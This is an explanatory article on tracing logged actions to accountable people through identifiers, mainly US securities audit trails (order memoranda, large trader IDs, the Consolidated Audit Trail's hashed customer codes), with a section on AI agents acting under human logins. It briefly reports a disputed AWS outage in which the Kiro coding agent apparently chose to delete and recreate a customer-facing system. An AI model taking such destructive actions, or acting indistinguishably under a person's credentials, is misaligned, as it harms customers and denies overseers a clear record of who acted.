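# Attributing Logged Actions to Accountable Persons Through Identifiers in Audit Records

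## What does it take to trace a logged action to a person?

An audit record is a stored entry of what happened in a computer system, when, and under which codes. Organisations keep these records partly to work out later who was behind an action. The entries often contain codes instead of names, and a code helps to hold someone to account only if it leads to an identifiable person or firm. Financial markets have rules and registers for linking codes to people and firms. Companies that give AI agents (AI systems that take actions in other software) access to their systems also need to make these links.

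Here are two audit records, each shortened to one line. The stock order comes from sample records for brokers in CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Tech Specs Reporting Scenarios* (2025). The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the US database of orders and trades in listed shares and options.

```
17 Apr 2018 15:30:35.234456 | new order O11111 | buy 500 XYZ at 10.00 | account INS001
```

The example values for the agent action come from GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*. GitHub is a site where programmers store and review code, and the action is opening a pull request, a proposal to change some of that code.

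```
pull_request.create | actor_is_agent: true | session 012345a6... | user: octocat
```

The log line for the stock order gives the time to a millionth of a second but doesn't identify a person. INS001 is a code that the broker made up for an account. The agent line lists octocat as the user, presumably a human, since GitHub defines the "user" field as the person who initiated the event. Octocat started the software that opened the pull request, but the key fields that GitHub lists don't include the AI model behind that software or anyone responsible for supervising it.

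### From a code to a name

MITRE's *Terminology*, an archived glossary for designers of logging systems, treats "audit record", "event record" and "log entry" as synonyms. The *audit log* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an audit log as a chronological record of system activities.

NIST also lists what each record should contain, and CSF Tools' *Audit Record Content* reproduces the list: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the "individuals, subjects, objects, or entities" involved. On a plain reading, the name of a running program would satisfy that last item. The previous version of the requirement was more specific. Under it, organisations had to make sure they could trace each user's actions uniquely to that user, so that the user could answer for them.

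An identifier is a code in a record that stands for one person, firm, account, agent or model. The *Glossary* in NIST's digital identity guidelines adds that the code must belong to a single entity "within a given context" and is never reassigned to another entity in that context. For example, INS001 identifies one account at one broker, but another broker may use the same code for someone else.

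Pseudonymous identifiers distinguish people without showing who they are. INS001 is pseudonymous to anyone outside the brokerage. An outside analyst who sees it on Monday and again on Thursday can tell that the same account traded twice, but not whose account it is.

Resolution means looking up an identifier in a register to find whom or what it stood for at the time of the action. (NIST uses "identity resolution" for an earlier step, collecting enough information about an applicant to tell them apart from everyone else.) Resolution requires that the record contains the identifier and that a register, meaning any list that pairs identifiers with what they stand for, covers the date of the action. A list of current account holders won't show who held an account when an order was placed in 2018 if the account has since changed hands. Whoever is asking also needs the right to consult the register.

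Brokers' books have all of this. eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* contains Rule 17a-3 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The rule requires a broker to keep the name and address of the beneficial owner of each cash or margin account, so INS001 can be traced to an owner. The broker must also list every "associated person", roughly its staff and representatives, with every internal code the firm has assigned to each of them, so a clerk's initials or number on an order ticket can be matched to a name. In some cases the broker must produce a record of who entered an order when a securities regulator asks for it, but the rule gives no such right to whoever sold the 500 shares.

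Attribution is connecting a logged action to a person or firm. It requires resolving the identifiers in the record and deciding which person to look for. It doesn't by itself settle who is to blame.

### Five parties to one order

That decision is harder than it sounds because "who did it?" can mean at least five things: who typed or triggered the action, who decided on it, whom it was done for, who was supervising, and which firm is legally responsible for it.

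Suppose INS001 belongs to a small pension fund. The fund has given Dana, a representative at the brokerage, discretion over the account, so Dana can trade without asking first. Dana decides to buy 500 shares of XYZ, which the fund will own, and tells Lee, an assistant, to enter the order. Maria runs the desk and answers for what both of them do. The brokerage sends the order to the exchange and is the firm that regulators will write to. In this ordinary arrangement, five different people and organizations have a role in one order.

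The account code in the CAT line leads to the fund. The broker's next record, for the route to the exchange, adds a code for the firm. Dana, Lee and Maria appear in neither record. To find Dana and Lee, an investigator would go to the order memorandum that Rule 17a-3 requires the broker to write. It must show the account, the associated person responsible for the account (Dana), and anyone else who entered or accepted the order for the customer (Lee). It must also mark an order that the firm or its representative placed under discretion, which would show the investigator that Dana made the decision, not the fund. FINRA's *Books and Records*, staff guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, gives much the same list.

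The memorandum must normally identify Lee, but it can leave Lee out if the brokerage's electronic system generates it and has no field for a second person. The brokerage must then be able to give regulators a separate record that identifies Lee. The memorandum doesn't have to identify Maria. The brokerage, not any of the three people, must keep these records.

Other rules divide the roles differently. Investment advisers manage money but often trade through someone else's brokerage. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Are you Retaining Correct Order Memorandum?* (2007) quotes an SEC rule that requires them to record who recommended the trade, who placed it, the account, and the broker. The rule separates the first two because they can easily be different people.

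Often one person fills all these roles. Someone who buys ten shares on a phone decides on the trade, enters the order and trades for their own benefit, with no supervisor. The memorandum then needs only a note that the customer entered the order on an electronic system. A record with one name is adequate for that order but badly incomplete for the pension fund's, although the CAT line looks much the same in both cases.

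### How attribution fails

Even when it's clear which party one wants, the code may not get there. It can fail in five ways, all of them familiar from ordinary life:

- The code is missing. A parcel arrives with no sender's name on it.
- The code is shared. Six people in an office open the stationery cupboard with the same door code.
- The code is false. A student signs the attendance sheet for a friend who is still in bed.
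- The code is out of date. Someone rings an old friend's number and gets a stranger, because the phone company has reissued it.
- The code is impossible to look up. A driver notes the number plate of the car that hit theirs, and the licensing office won't release the owner's name.

Some of these failures are worse than others. A missing code is easy to notice, although no register can recover it afterwards. A code that nobody can look up may become useful later if a court orders the holder of the register to open it. A false code is worse, because it resolves to a real person who had nothing to do with the action. A stale code can do the same if the register has no dates. NIST defines "non-repudiation" as protection against an individual falsely denying a transaction. The attendance sheet offers no such protection, because a student who did attend can say "that wasn't me" just as the friend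 in bed truthfully can.

### When software acts under a person's login

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, often many in a row, toward a goal that someone has set. Its model is the trained program that determines the next action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the rest of the agent as a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, and a scaffold, which adds tools and memory. The model provider is the organisation that supplies the model, and the deploying firm is the one that puts the agent to work and sets what it may do. These are often different companies, and a third may have built the harness.

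The supervisor is the named person inside the deploying firm who is accountable for what the agent does. Reid and colleagues argue that every agent should have an identifiable party who is accountable for its actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. Part of their reasoning is that the usual deterrents don't work on software, since nobody can sack or sue an agent and its identity may last only as long as a task. A trace therefore has to continue past the agent to a human or a firm.

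The five questions can be applied to octocat's pull request. Octocat triggered it. The beneficiary is probably octocat's employer, which is also the deploying firm. The supervisor might be octocat or a team leader who doesn't appear in the log line. It is harder to say who decided on the action. Octocat chose the task, but the model's run produced the particular lines of code, and no human may have considered them before the pull request appeared. For a stock order, a person or program picked the share and the price, but an instruction to an agent can be much vaguer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online logins, contrasts a button click, which is a clear and checkable grant of intent, with a forwarded email thread that the agent has to interpret before it can act.

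GitHub's log at least flags the actor as an agent. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that when Copilot, its coding agent, commits a change, the commit lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to a log of the whole session. South found, however, that services often log an agent's call on a user's behalf in a way that is indistinguishable from the user's own action, because the agent has logged in as the user. The identifier in such a record names the right account and resolves to a real person, but it doesn't show whether that person or an agent acted.

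A December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, involved this kind of ambiguity. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relayed a Financial Times report that blamed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, for 13 hours of disruption. Amazon replied, in a statement quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, that an engineer had been using a role (a set of permissions) broader than expected, and that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". It added that Kiro asks for authorization by default. A log entry that recorded only the engineer's role would fit both accounts. Both may well be true, in that the tool chose the action and the engineer's permissions allowed it. Looking up a single code can't settle both who decided on the action and who held the access.

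Tracing an agent's actions can also fail in the ordinary ways, sometimes in new forms. Reid and colleagues use "attribution" more broadly than it is used above, and split it into causal attribution (which agent produced the outcome) and principal attribution (who authorised the agent). They describe how principal attribution can fail inside a single organisation. An agent may act through a service account (a login for software) that several people share. It may serve many people while the log omits whose task it was doing. Or the organisation may have given the agent an identifier without linking it to an accountable person. They think mature standards can already close these gaps, and recommend giving each agent its own persistent identifier, tied to a named owner, instead of letting it use a person's credentials. One tool for this is a delegation token, a credential with separate entries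 for the human and the agent.

Tracing gets harder when an action crosses organisations, because each firm keeps its own log and the logs may share no identifiers. South describes an extreme case, in which some services let any software agent register itself and immediately receive an identifier that isn't linked to a developer, a company or anyone else. Every record then contains a unique identifier, but the service can't use it to trace the action to a person.

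A stock order can also be an action by an AI agent. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reported in July that US lawmakers were questioning the SEC about the safety of trading by AI agents, after the brokerage Robinhood released AI trading tools. If an agent bought 500 shares of XYZ through a customer's own login, the broker's memorandum could carry the usual note that the customer entered the order electronically. Unless the broker recorded something more, the note would be the same whether the customer or the agent had placed the order.

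## How does a large trader identification number show who decided on a trade?

In the pension fund's order, the account code identified the fund, although Dana had picked the shares. For the largest traders, US rules add a second code to the record, which identifies whoever makes the decisions. The SEC issues this code, the large trader identification number (LTID), under its Rule 13h-1.

### What the SEC couldn't see

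Before the rule, the SEC investigated trading by asking brokers for "blue sheets", which were paper questionnaires until electronic files replaced them in the late 1980s. According to the SEC's *Large Trader Reporting* (2011), which adopted the rule, the broker supplied the customer's name, address and tax number, the account number, and the share, quantity, price and date of the trade. The file did not include the time of the trade or a uniform code for the trader.

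Without times, investigators could sometimes infer the order of events from the price, but this is only plausible when the price moves mostly in one direction. The missing code was a problem when someone traded through many accounts and brokers. Wellington Management, an investment adviser, told the SEC that its clients had over 400,000 account numbers at brokers and that it kept no list of them. A blue sheet on one of those accounts could correctly name the client without showing that Wellington chose the shares.

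Congress gave the SEC power to make large traders identify themselves in 1990, after the market falls of October 1987 and October 1989. The SEC proposed a system in 1991 and another in 1994, but adopted neither. It proposed a third in April 2010. A few weeks later, on 6 May, the prices of many US shares collapsed and recovered very quickly, and SEC staff found that reconstructing even a few hours of trading took an enormous amount of work. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2011.

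### Decision-makers and owners

The LTID belongs to the person or firm with "investment discretion" over an account. Under the rule, that means anyone who has authority to determine what the account buys and sells, or who in fact makes those decisions "even though some other person may have responsibility" for them.

An employee's discretion counts as the employer's. If Dana's brokerage trades enough across all the accounts it controls, the LTID on INS001 will be the brokerage's. The pension fund owns the shares, but it doesn't need an LTID unless it makes large trading decisions of its own.

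One trade association asked the SEC to exempt pension fund managers, and the SEC refused because the managers exercise discretion over the trades. It applied the same reasoning to retirement plans in which employees pick their own investments from a menu. The employees have the discretion in these plans, because the trustee who places the trades only follows instructions and the employer who drew up the menu doesn't choose investments for them. Few employees will ever trade enough to need an identification number.

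Identifying the person who decides on trades, rather than the owners of the shares, suits the rule's main purpose, which is to work out why a market moved. A thousand clients of one adviser may all sell on the same afternoon because the adviser decided to, and a list of their names would obscure that. Owners can also be hard to find. The Senate committee that reported on the 1990 law noted that many brokers had no record of who really owned shares held through foreign banks.

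### How much trading makes a large trader

A person becomes a large trader by trading at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a calendar day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a calendar month. The total covers all listed shares and options and counts both purchases and sales, so someone who buys $12 million of stock in the morning and sells it that afternoon has traded $24 million. Some transactions don't count, including gifts, mergers and a company's purchases of its own shares.

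The SEC hasn't raised the activity thresholds for registering as a large trader since 2011. Khan (2026), an individual investor, asked it to double them and then adjust them every few years in *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds*. By Khan's figures, average daily volume has grown from about 7.8 billion shares to 19.4 billion, so the rule now covers people who aren't large traders by today's standards. This is a fair complaint about paperwork. The SEC's *Supporting Statement for the Paperwork Reduction Act Information Collection Submission* estimates that a first registration takes about 20 hours, and that 1,175 traders register and 9,750 update their details each year. But covering more traders helps with tracing trades, because more of the records then carry an identification number.

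### From registration to record

A trader that crosses a threshold must promptly file Form 13H with the SEC, normally within ten days. The trader must describe its businesses and general strategy, provide an organisation chart, and list its executives and directors or partners, along with every broker where it has an account. A named person must submit the form and give contact details.

The SEC's filing system then emails the trader an eight-digit number. The trader must give this LTID to every broker that trades for it and tell each broker which accounts it applies to. The broker adds the LTID and the time of execution to its records of trades in those accounts, and must have the records ready by the next morning, whereas brokers generally had ten business days to answer blue-sheet requests. The SEC can ask a broker for all its records under one LTID, and estimated that it might send each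 of about 480 brokers 100 requests for large trader data a year.

The LTID is attached to the account, not to each order. When two large traders have discretion over the same account, every trade in it must carry both numbers, according to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Large Trader Reporting* (2017). The record therefore narrows the decision down to two firms, and an investigator has to ask them which one made it.

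Form 13H links each identification number to a trader. The trader must file the form every year and after any quarter in which its details change, so the information on file can be about three months out of date. When one large trader absorbs another, the survivor lists the old company's number on its own form so that the SEC can still trace it. The filings aren't public. Congress, other federal agencies and, in some cases, the courts can get information from them, but the SEC won't tell a broker whether a customer's registration is still active.

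### One group, three funds and two brokers

The SEC wanted large traders to register at the top of a corporate group, so that one number would cover all the trading under common control. Several fund managers objected that lumping together people who decide independently would confuse an investigation into, say, market manipulation. The SEC kept its approach but allowed a group to add a suffix to the number to mark a desk, division or subsidiary.

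Here is an invented example. Calder is a parent company with three subsidiaries, which separately manage the Oak, Elm and Ash funds. They use two brokers, North and South. One day in March, Oak and Elm each trade 900,000 shares and Ash trades 400,000, all at about $5. None of them reaches 2 million shares or $20 million alone, but the group's total is 2.2 million shares, so Calder is a large trader. It registers, receives the number 40718265, and gives it to both brokers with a list of the funds' accounts. In April the funds trade XYZ on the same day:

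| Fund | Broker | Trade in XYZ | LTID without suffixes | LTID with suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | North | sells 500,000 | 40718265-0000 | 40718265-0001 |
| Elm | North | sells 300,000 | 40718265-0000 | 40718265-0002 |
| Elm | South | sells 200,000 | 40718265-0000 | 40718265-0002 |
| Ash | South | buys 400,000 | 40718265-0000 | 40718265-0003 |

Before the rule, the SEC would have received files from two brokers about three funds with different names. Now it can ask both brokers for trades under the number 40718265 and see that one group sold a million shares and bought 400,000.

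Without suffixes, the brokers fill the last four places with zeros, so all four trades have the same code. Someone looking for manipulation sees one large trader buying and selling the same share on the same day. The account numbers show that different funds were involved, but not whether one team or three made the decisions. With suffixes, Elm's two sales have the same code although they went through different brokers, and the purchase has Ash's code. That looks more like managers who disagreed about XYZ, but it isn't proof, because the suffixes only show how Calder has labelled its units and the managers could still have talked to each other.

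Calder doesn't have to use suffixes. It could also give Oak and Elm the same one. The 2011 instructions didn't allow that, but the SEC's staff now lets related companies share a suffix if they have something in common, such as a line of business. If the codes are too broad, the SEC can ask Calder to break the trading down further, and Calder must answer promptly.

A group's number can also end up on trades that the group didn't decide on. The rule presumes that anyone with 25% or more of a company's voting shares controls it. In one SEC example, a broker owns 33% of a trading firm, and the firm's trades carry the broker's LTID. The SEC reasons that a shareholder of that size can materially influence the firm's investment decisions. Even if that's true, an investigator who looks up the LTID finds an influential shareholder and still has to find out who at the trading firm chose the trades.

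### Traders who haven't registered

The system depends on traders identifying themselves, so the rule gives brokers a backup role. If a broker knows or has reason to know that a customer is a large trader, and the customer hasn't supplied an LTID, the broker must treat the customer as an "Unidentified Large Trader". It assigns the customer a code beginning with ULT, such as ULT00001-0000, and keeps the customer's name, address, tax number and account opening date along with the trades. It doesn't have to stop doing business with the customer.

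A broker only has to consider trades that go through its own firm, and it doesn't have to establish whether customers who cross the thresholds really are large traders. It can protect itself with reasonable procedures to spot these customers, give them unidentified large trader (ULT) codes and tell them that they may need to register, provided it doesn't actually know of a large trader it has missed. In an SEC example, a customer trades $22 million in a day through one broker. The broker must use a ULT code, but the customer may not have to register if someone else made the decisions.

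A large trader's trades can also be filed with no code. A trader who puts $12 million through each of two brokers on one day, and trades little for the rest of the month, has traded $24 million that day and must register. If the trader doesn't, neither broker has reason to know, and both will file the trades with no code. Even when both brokers notice the customer, each assigns its own ULT code, so the SEC has to match names and tax numbers to see that the two codes belong to the same person. When a foreign firm trades for its own clients through a US broker, the broker has to record the firm but not the clients.

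FINRA's *Large Trader Reporting* lists examiners' findings that some brokers had no written procedures for the rule, some didn't monitor for unregistered large traders, and some left the LTID off their blue-sheet reports. The SEC's examiners published an alert in December 2020, which FindKnowDo's *OCIE Alerts Investment Advisers and Broker-Dealers to Large Trader Compliance Obligations* summarises as a warning about recordkeeping, monitoring and blue-sheet reporting.

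A missing LTID is harder to notice than most missing codes because most brokerage accounts properly have no LTID. When a broker omits a required one, the trade looks like a small investor's. FINRA recommends checking that the LTID is present and correctly formatted before submitting blue sheets. It also suggests that brokers require institutional customers to supply the number when they open an account.

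### What the number leaves out

When everyone complies, the LTID gives a decision-making firm the same code at every broker, however many clients' accounts it trades through, which account codes can't do. In 2011, the SEC thought the planned consolidated audit trail (CAT) would not replace the LTID. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (April 2026) lists the LTID among the data sources the agency might change, and the CAT's own customer codes may now make the LTID redundant.

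Traders below the thresholds don't have an LTID. Someone who trades $9 million of stock on each of 21 days in a month stays under the $20 million daily threshold, and the $189 million total is under the monthly one, so they don't have to register if their share counts are also low enough. When investigators suspect a smaller trader of insider trading or another violation, they have to rely on the account and the broker's order memorandum.

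The LTID also doesn't identify anyone within the firm. Since the rule treats employees' decisions as their employer's, the code doesn't include Dana's name, and a suffix would narrow the search only to Dana's desk or subsidiary. Form 13H names the firm's executives, directors or partners and the person who submitted the form, but they may never have seen the order. Someone at the SEC would have to ask the firm who made the decision and rely on its records.

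The LTID does not identify a trading program either, whereas an algorithm ID would. This matters because program trading was one of the reasons for the rule. The SEC cited estimates that high-frequency traders, who use computers to trade at great speed, accounted for half or more of US share volume. A high-frequency trading firm might describe its business on Form 13H as "proprietary trading focusing on statistical arbitrage", one of the SEC's sample answers. It could run fifty programs under that description, all trading with the same LTID.

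## How does the Consolidated Audit Trail connect orders to customers without storing their names?

Large trader numbers identify only people and firms that trade a lot. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the database that the pension fund's order line came from, has a code for everyone who trades listed shares or options through a US broker, including someone who buys ten shares. Regulators can use the code to collect one customer's orders from every broker. The CAT used to store customers' names as well, but in January 2026 the SEC approved a plan to remove them.

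### Why the SEC wanted one database

Before the CAT, US regulators had several separate audit trails. FINRA's predecessor had to build one for Nasdaq shares under a 1996 settlement with the SEC, and a group of options exchanges had to build another after a settlement in 2000. The SEC says in its April 2026 concept release, issued to gather comments before it proposes any rules, that combining these trails with blue sheets and other files was slow and prone to error.

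A broker may split one customer's order among three exchanges, combine part of it with other customers' orders, or pass it to another broker. The SEC concluded that regulators couldn't practically follow orders through these steps. In July 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build and run one audit trail together. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and reporting began in 2020. In July 2024 the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the system was complete.

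### Who counts as a customer

The plan's definition of "Customer" covers the account holder and anyone else whose instructions to trade in the account the broker may accept. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) gives spouses, investment advisers, trustees and people with a power of attorney as examples of such people. A field in the CAT's customer database records whether each person is a holder who can trade, a holder who can't, a representative of the broker, or a third party.

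Under this definition, the pension fund is a customer because it holds the account, and Dana is one because Dana can decide what the account trades. The order line contains only the account code INS001, but the customer database should link that code to both of them. Lee only typed in the order and Maria only supervises, so neither is a customer. The CAT can therefore help answer two of the five questions about who did it: whom the order was for and who had the power to decide on it.

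### From a tax number to a customer code

Suppose Priya has an account at each of two brokers, North and South. Each broker creates a code for its own account, called a Firm Designated ID (FDID), and puts it on every order for that account. North's code is N-3381 and South's is 90417S, so the codes don't show that the accounts have the same owner. The CAT checks that the FDID on each order exists in the customer database and was active on the trade date, which should catch some out-of-date codes.

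Both brokers hold Priya's Social Security number, which is also her tax number, but they don't send it to the CAT. Each runs it through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any input into a long string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to run the calculation backwards. The resulting string is the transformed identifier (TID). The same input always produces the same string, so North and South get the same TID. They send it to an isolated part of the CAT, separately from the rest of the customer information.

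That part of the CAT transforms the TID again to create the CAT Customer-ID (CCID), which it doesn't share with the brokers. If regulators searched by TID instead, any broker that knew Priya's tax number could calculate the code they used for her. The CAT sends the CCID to the customer database, which pairs it with both of her FDIDs. Every day the CAT copies these pairings to the separate database of orders, so each order carries the customer's CCID as well as the broker's account code.

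The example looks like this, with invented values:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Account code (FDID) | N-3381 | 90417S |
| Tax number in the broker's files | 000-12-3456 | 000-12-3456 |
| TID that the broker sends | 9f3c...a1 | 9f3c...a1 |
| CCID that the CAT creates | 70215588 | 70215588 |
| Order on 3 March | 10:01, buy 4,000 XYZ | 10:04, buy 4,000 XYZ |

If another company announces a takeover of XYZ on 4 March, an investigator will want to know who bought XYZ shares just before. The CCID shows that one customer bought 8,000 shares, split equally between two brokers, although the account codes alone suggest two separate buyers. The investigator can then search for the same CCID to see the customer's other trades, without knowing that the customer is Priya.

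### Where the customer code goes wrong

The CCID is linked to an order through the account, so it doesn't show who placed the order when several people can trade in that account. If Priya's husband Omar has authority over the South account, he has his own CCID, and the customer database pairs 90417S with both his code and Priya's. A search for Omar's code could then return the purchase on 3 March even if Priya made it. The SEC has found that search results for an authorised trader don't always match what brokers report when it asks them directly, and it thinks this design may be partly or mostly the cause. An investigator still needs the broker's order memorandum to find out who gave a particular instruction.

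The code also depends on the broker using the right tax number. If a clerk at South swaps two digits, South sends a different TID and Priya gets a second CCID. If the mistyped number belongs to someone else, Priya's trades at South will appear under that person's code. The SEC doesn't believe the CAT's checks would generally catch swapped digits. It thinks such errors are rare for Americans and companies because its staff don't often come across them, though this is weak evidence about errors that are hard to notice.

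Foreign customers are harder to identify consistently. Someone might open one account with a passport and another with a permanent resident number, which would produce two TIDs and two CCIDs. The CAT specifies which document brokers should use and marks foreign customers' trades, so investigators at least know when one person may have more than one CCID.

### How the CAT lost its names

The 2016 plan required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number. The CAT kept these details apart from the orders, and regulators needed separate approval to see them. Brokers and exchanges still objected to having so much personal information in one place.

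In March 2020, the SEC let the exchanges and FINRA stop collecting Social Security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. Brokers then had to report only a name, an address and a year of birth for each person, along with the TID. Security experts from brokerage firms had helped design the two-stage code that made this possible.

In February 2025, the SEC went further and let brokers leave out the names, addresses and birth years of people with US tax numbers. Many brokers kept reporting them. By September, about 12% of customer records contained dummy values. When an address hadn't changed, regulators couldn't tell whether it was still correct or the broker had stopped updating it.

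The order of 13 January 2026 ended the reporting of names, addresses and birth years for all customers, including foreigners and companies. It also ended the reporting of employer identification numbers, the tax numbers of companies. Brokers sent these as plain text, and because they have nine digits, like Social Security numbers, a broker could put a person's number in the company field by mistake. Brokers still turn company tax numbers into TIDs, so companies still get CCIDs.

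The change matters more for companies than for individuals because companies do most of the trading. In the second quarter of 2025, legal entities accounted for about 89% of the dollar value of share trading in the CAT's data.

The SEC also ordered the deletion of the personal details that the CAT already held, and exempted the exchanges from the rule that normally requires them to preserve their records. Under the timetable the exchanges proposed, the old details would be hidden from regulators after about three months. Deletion would start nine to twelve months after the CAT has moved its remaining data to a new system and checked it, and would take another two or three months. On that schedule, the old names are unlikely to be completely gone before 2027.

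The SEC gave two main reasons for the change. A thief who knows a customer's name, address and year of birth may be able to impersonate the customer to a broker, or the broker to the customer, although nobody is known to have breached the CAT. Regulators can also get the same details from brokers when they need them. The exchanges expect to save $7 million to $9 million a year, or about 5% of the CAT's estimated operating costs for 2025.

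Better Markets, an advocacy group, opposed the change. It argued that the CAT existed partly to identify wrongdoers quickly and that thieves could steal the same details from banks and brokers anyway. The SEC replied that the exchanges can control what the CAT stores, though not what happens at banks. That answers the point about thieves, since removing one copy leaves one fewer place to steal the details from. The SEC largely concedes that Better Markets is right about speed.

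### Finding a name now

An investigator who has Priya's CCID can look it up in the customer database, which returns N-3381 at North and 90417S at South. The investigator then asks either broker who owns the account, since both should give the same name. The broker can answer from the records that Rule 17a-3 requires it to keep.

Looking up a name in the CAT generally took minutes. A blue-sheet request can take the full ten business days, because brokers don't have to answer sooner even if a regulator asks them to. The exchanges said the delay would rarely matter. The SEC's staff agreed that it generally doesn't slow investigations much, since investigators usually have to contact the broker anyway. The SEC expects more trouble when it has to reconstruct a market crash, which is urgent and can involve hundreds of requests. It also acknowledged that deleting foreign customers' details could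 delay "swift and covert" action. Asking a broker for a name reveals that the SEC is interested in the account.

Finding a person's trades is harder when an investigator starts from a name. If someone reports that Priya has been trading on inside information, the investigator can no longer search the CAT for her name and address, and instead needs her Social Security number, which the search tool can convert into a CCID. Without that number, and without knowing which brokers she uses, the investigator might have to write to many firms, most of which have no record of her. The SEC admits that this may sometimes be impractical. Listed companies are easier to look up because they print their tax numbers in their annual reports.

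The SEC has also made it harder to find the victims of a fraud. Investigators could previously get their names and addresses from the CAT, but will now have to ask the brokers.

Removing customer names from the audit trail moves some of the privacy risk back to an older system, blue sheets. The New York Stock Exchange's group of exchanges told the SEC that it had gone back to blue sheets for customer details, and the Financial Information Forum (FIF), an industry group, noted that they contain Social Security numbers in plain text. The SEC made 5,109 blue-sheet requests in 2024, which produced 201,605 letters to brokers. SIFMA (2026), a trade group for the securities industry, asked the SEC to abolish blue sheets for shares and options and build a secure system for requesting the details of specific accounts. The SEC has urged the exchanges to work on such a system with brokers, but it didn't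 delay the removal of names until one was ready.

### Turning a TID back into a tax number

FIF argued that the CAT still holds personal information because anyone with a TID could work out the Social Security number behind it. SHA-256, the hash function that brokers use, can't be run backwards, but a Social Security number has nine digits, so there are only a billion possible inputs. In minutes, an attacker with an ordinary computer could hash all of them, save the results in a table and look up any TID. A stronger hash function wouldn't help much, because there would still be only a billion possible inputs.

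The exchanges replied that they had considered this risk when they designed the system, and that the CAT keeps TIDs in an isolated database. Only a few approved staff of the company that operates the CAT can temporarily access it, and only to fix operational problems. The SEC accepted this.

In its reply, the SEC discusses who can reach the TIDs and doesn't dispute FIF's arithmetic. Elsewhere in the same order, it says the operator can "trivially" work out the TID for every valid Social Security number, which lets the operator check that the TIDs brokers send are genuine. The TIDs are therefore only as safe as the database that holds them. A thief who stole that database would get a list of tax numbers without names, and would also need the separate database of orders to see what each person had traded.

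FIF asked why the CAT has to keep TIDs once it has created the CCIDs. The exchanges said the system wouldn't work without the TIDs. If the CAT deleted Priya's TID after creating 70215588, it couldn't recognise the TID when South sent it, so it would treat her as a new customer and give her a new CCID. The same would happen the next time North reported the same account, so the CCID couldn't even link the trades in one account over time.

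This is true of the CAT's current design, in which the operator looks up each incoming TID in a list to see whether it already has a CCID. It isn't true of every design, because a system could calculate the CCID from the TID with a secret key, which would always give the same CCID for the same TID without a stored list. The operator would have to protect the key instead, since someone who stole it could rebuild the list. FIF supported the January order and suggested changing how the CAT keeps TIDs as a later improvement.

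### Following one person's trades

SIFMA raised a different objection, which would apply even if the data were never stolen. Once a regulator has asked for the name behind one purchase of XYZ and learned that 70215588 is Priya, it can see all her other trades in shares and listed options, at every broker, and follow new ones for as long as she keeps trading. It doesn't need any evidence that she has done something wrong.

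The New York Stock Exchange replied that CCIDs contain no personal information and so pose no privacy risk. That is a poor answer to SIFMA's objection, which concerns what happens after a regulator has matched the code to a person. Once a regulator gets Priya's name from North, her CCID is no longer pseudonymous to that regulator.

The SEC said the plan's rules on security, access and logging are reasonably designed to stop regulators from using CCIDs for anything except regulation. These rules would help against an official who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity. They offer less protection in SIFMA's example, because a regulator who reads through the rest of Priya's trades can probably describe that as regulation. Limits on how long the CAT keeps data restrict how far back anyone can look.

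Some critics object to the CAT's existence. CEI, a free-market think tank, told the SEC that the database exceeds the agency's legal powers and raises serious constitutional concerns. Another commenter argued that it violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The SEC says that the CAT is within its authority and doesn't violate the Fourth Amendment. Removing names weakens the complaint that the government keeps a file on every investor, but doesn't fully answer it, because regulators can still get the name from a broker.

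### Does the CAT make the LTID redundant?

FIF also asked the SEC to stop requiring LTIDs in the CAT, because the SEC can already track a customer's activity by CCID. Its case against the rules on unidentified large traders was stronger. A trader who splits $24 million between two brokers in one day can go unnoticed by both, but the SEC could add up all the trades under the trader's CCID.

The LTID itself is harder to replace because a CCID belongs to only one person or legal entity with its own tax number. The three subsidiaries of Calder, the invented fund group, would normally have different tax numbers and therefore different CCIDs, but their shared LTID shows that they belong to one group.

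The CCID could, in principle, also serve the LTID's other purpose, identifying the firm that decides on trades for many clients. An investment adviser with authority over clients' accounts counts as a customer on each account, so one CCID should link all of those accounts. But the SEC has anecdotal evidence that the CAT doesn't always list advisers correctly, and doesn't know how often this happens.

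The January order made the LTID more useful for finding names. SEC staff can look up an LTID in the agency's own filings without asking a broker. They can also look up companies that have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code listed in a public register. The SEC kept both codes in the CAT for this reason, but said it would welcome further discussion of ending the large trader requirements.

### Plans to rebuild the CAT

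The CAT costs much more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated that it would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Trading had grown far beyond the plan's forecasts, and on one day in March 2025 the CAT received more than a trillion reports. The customer database accounts for about a fifth of the CAT's estimated 2025 operating costs, so it was an obvious place to look for savings.

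In December 2025, the SEC published a proposal from the CAT's operators to cut costs further. Its exhibits included draft wording from the operators' original proposal that would have eliminated the customer database and the CCID. The SEC approved a cost-saving amendment on 27 March 2026. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) says that this amendment shortens data retention, reduces some processing and reporting, and limits functions that regulators rarely use. The article doesn't mention ending the CCID. The SEC's concept release in April has sections on how the CAT generates CCIDs, the LTID, replacing blue sheets, and privacy, so the SEC was still treating the CCID as part of the system.

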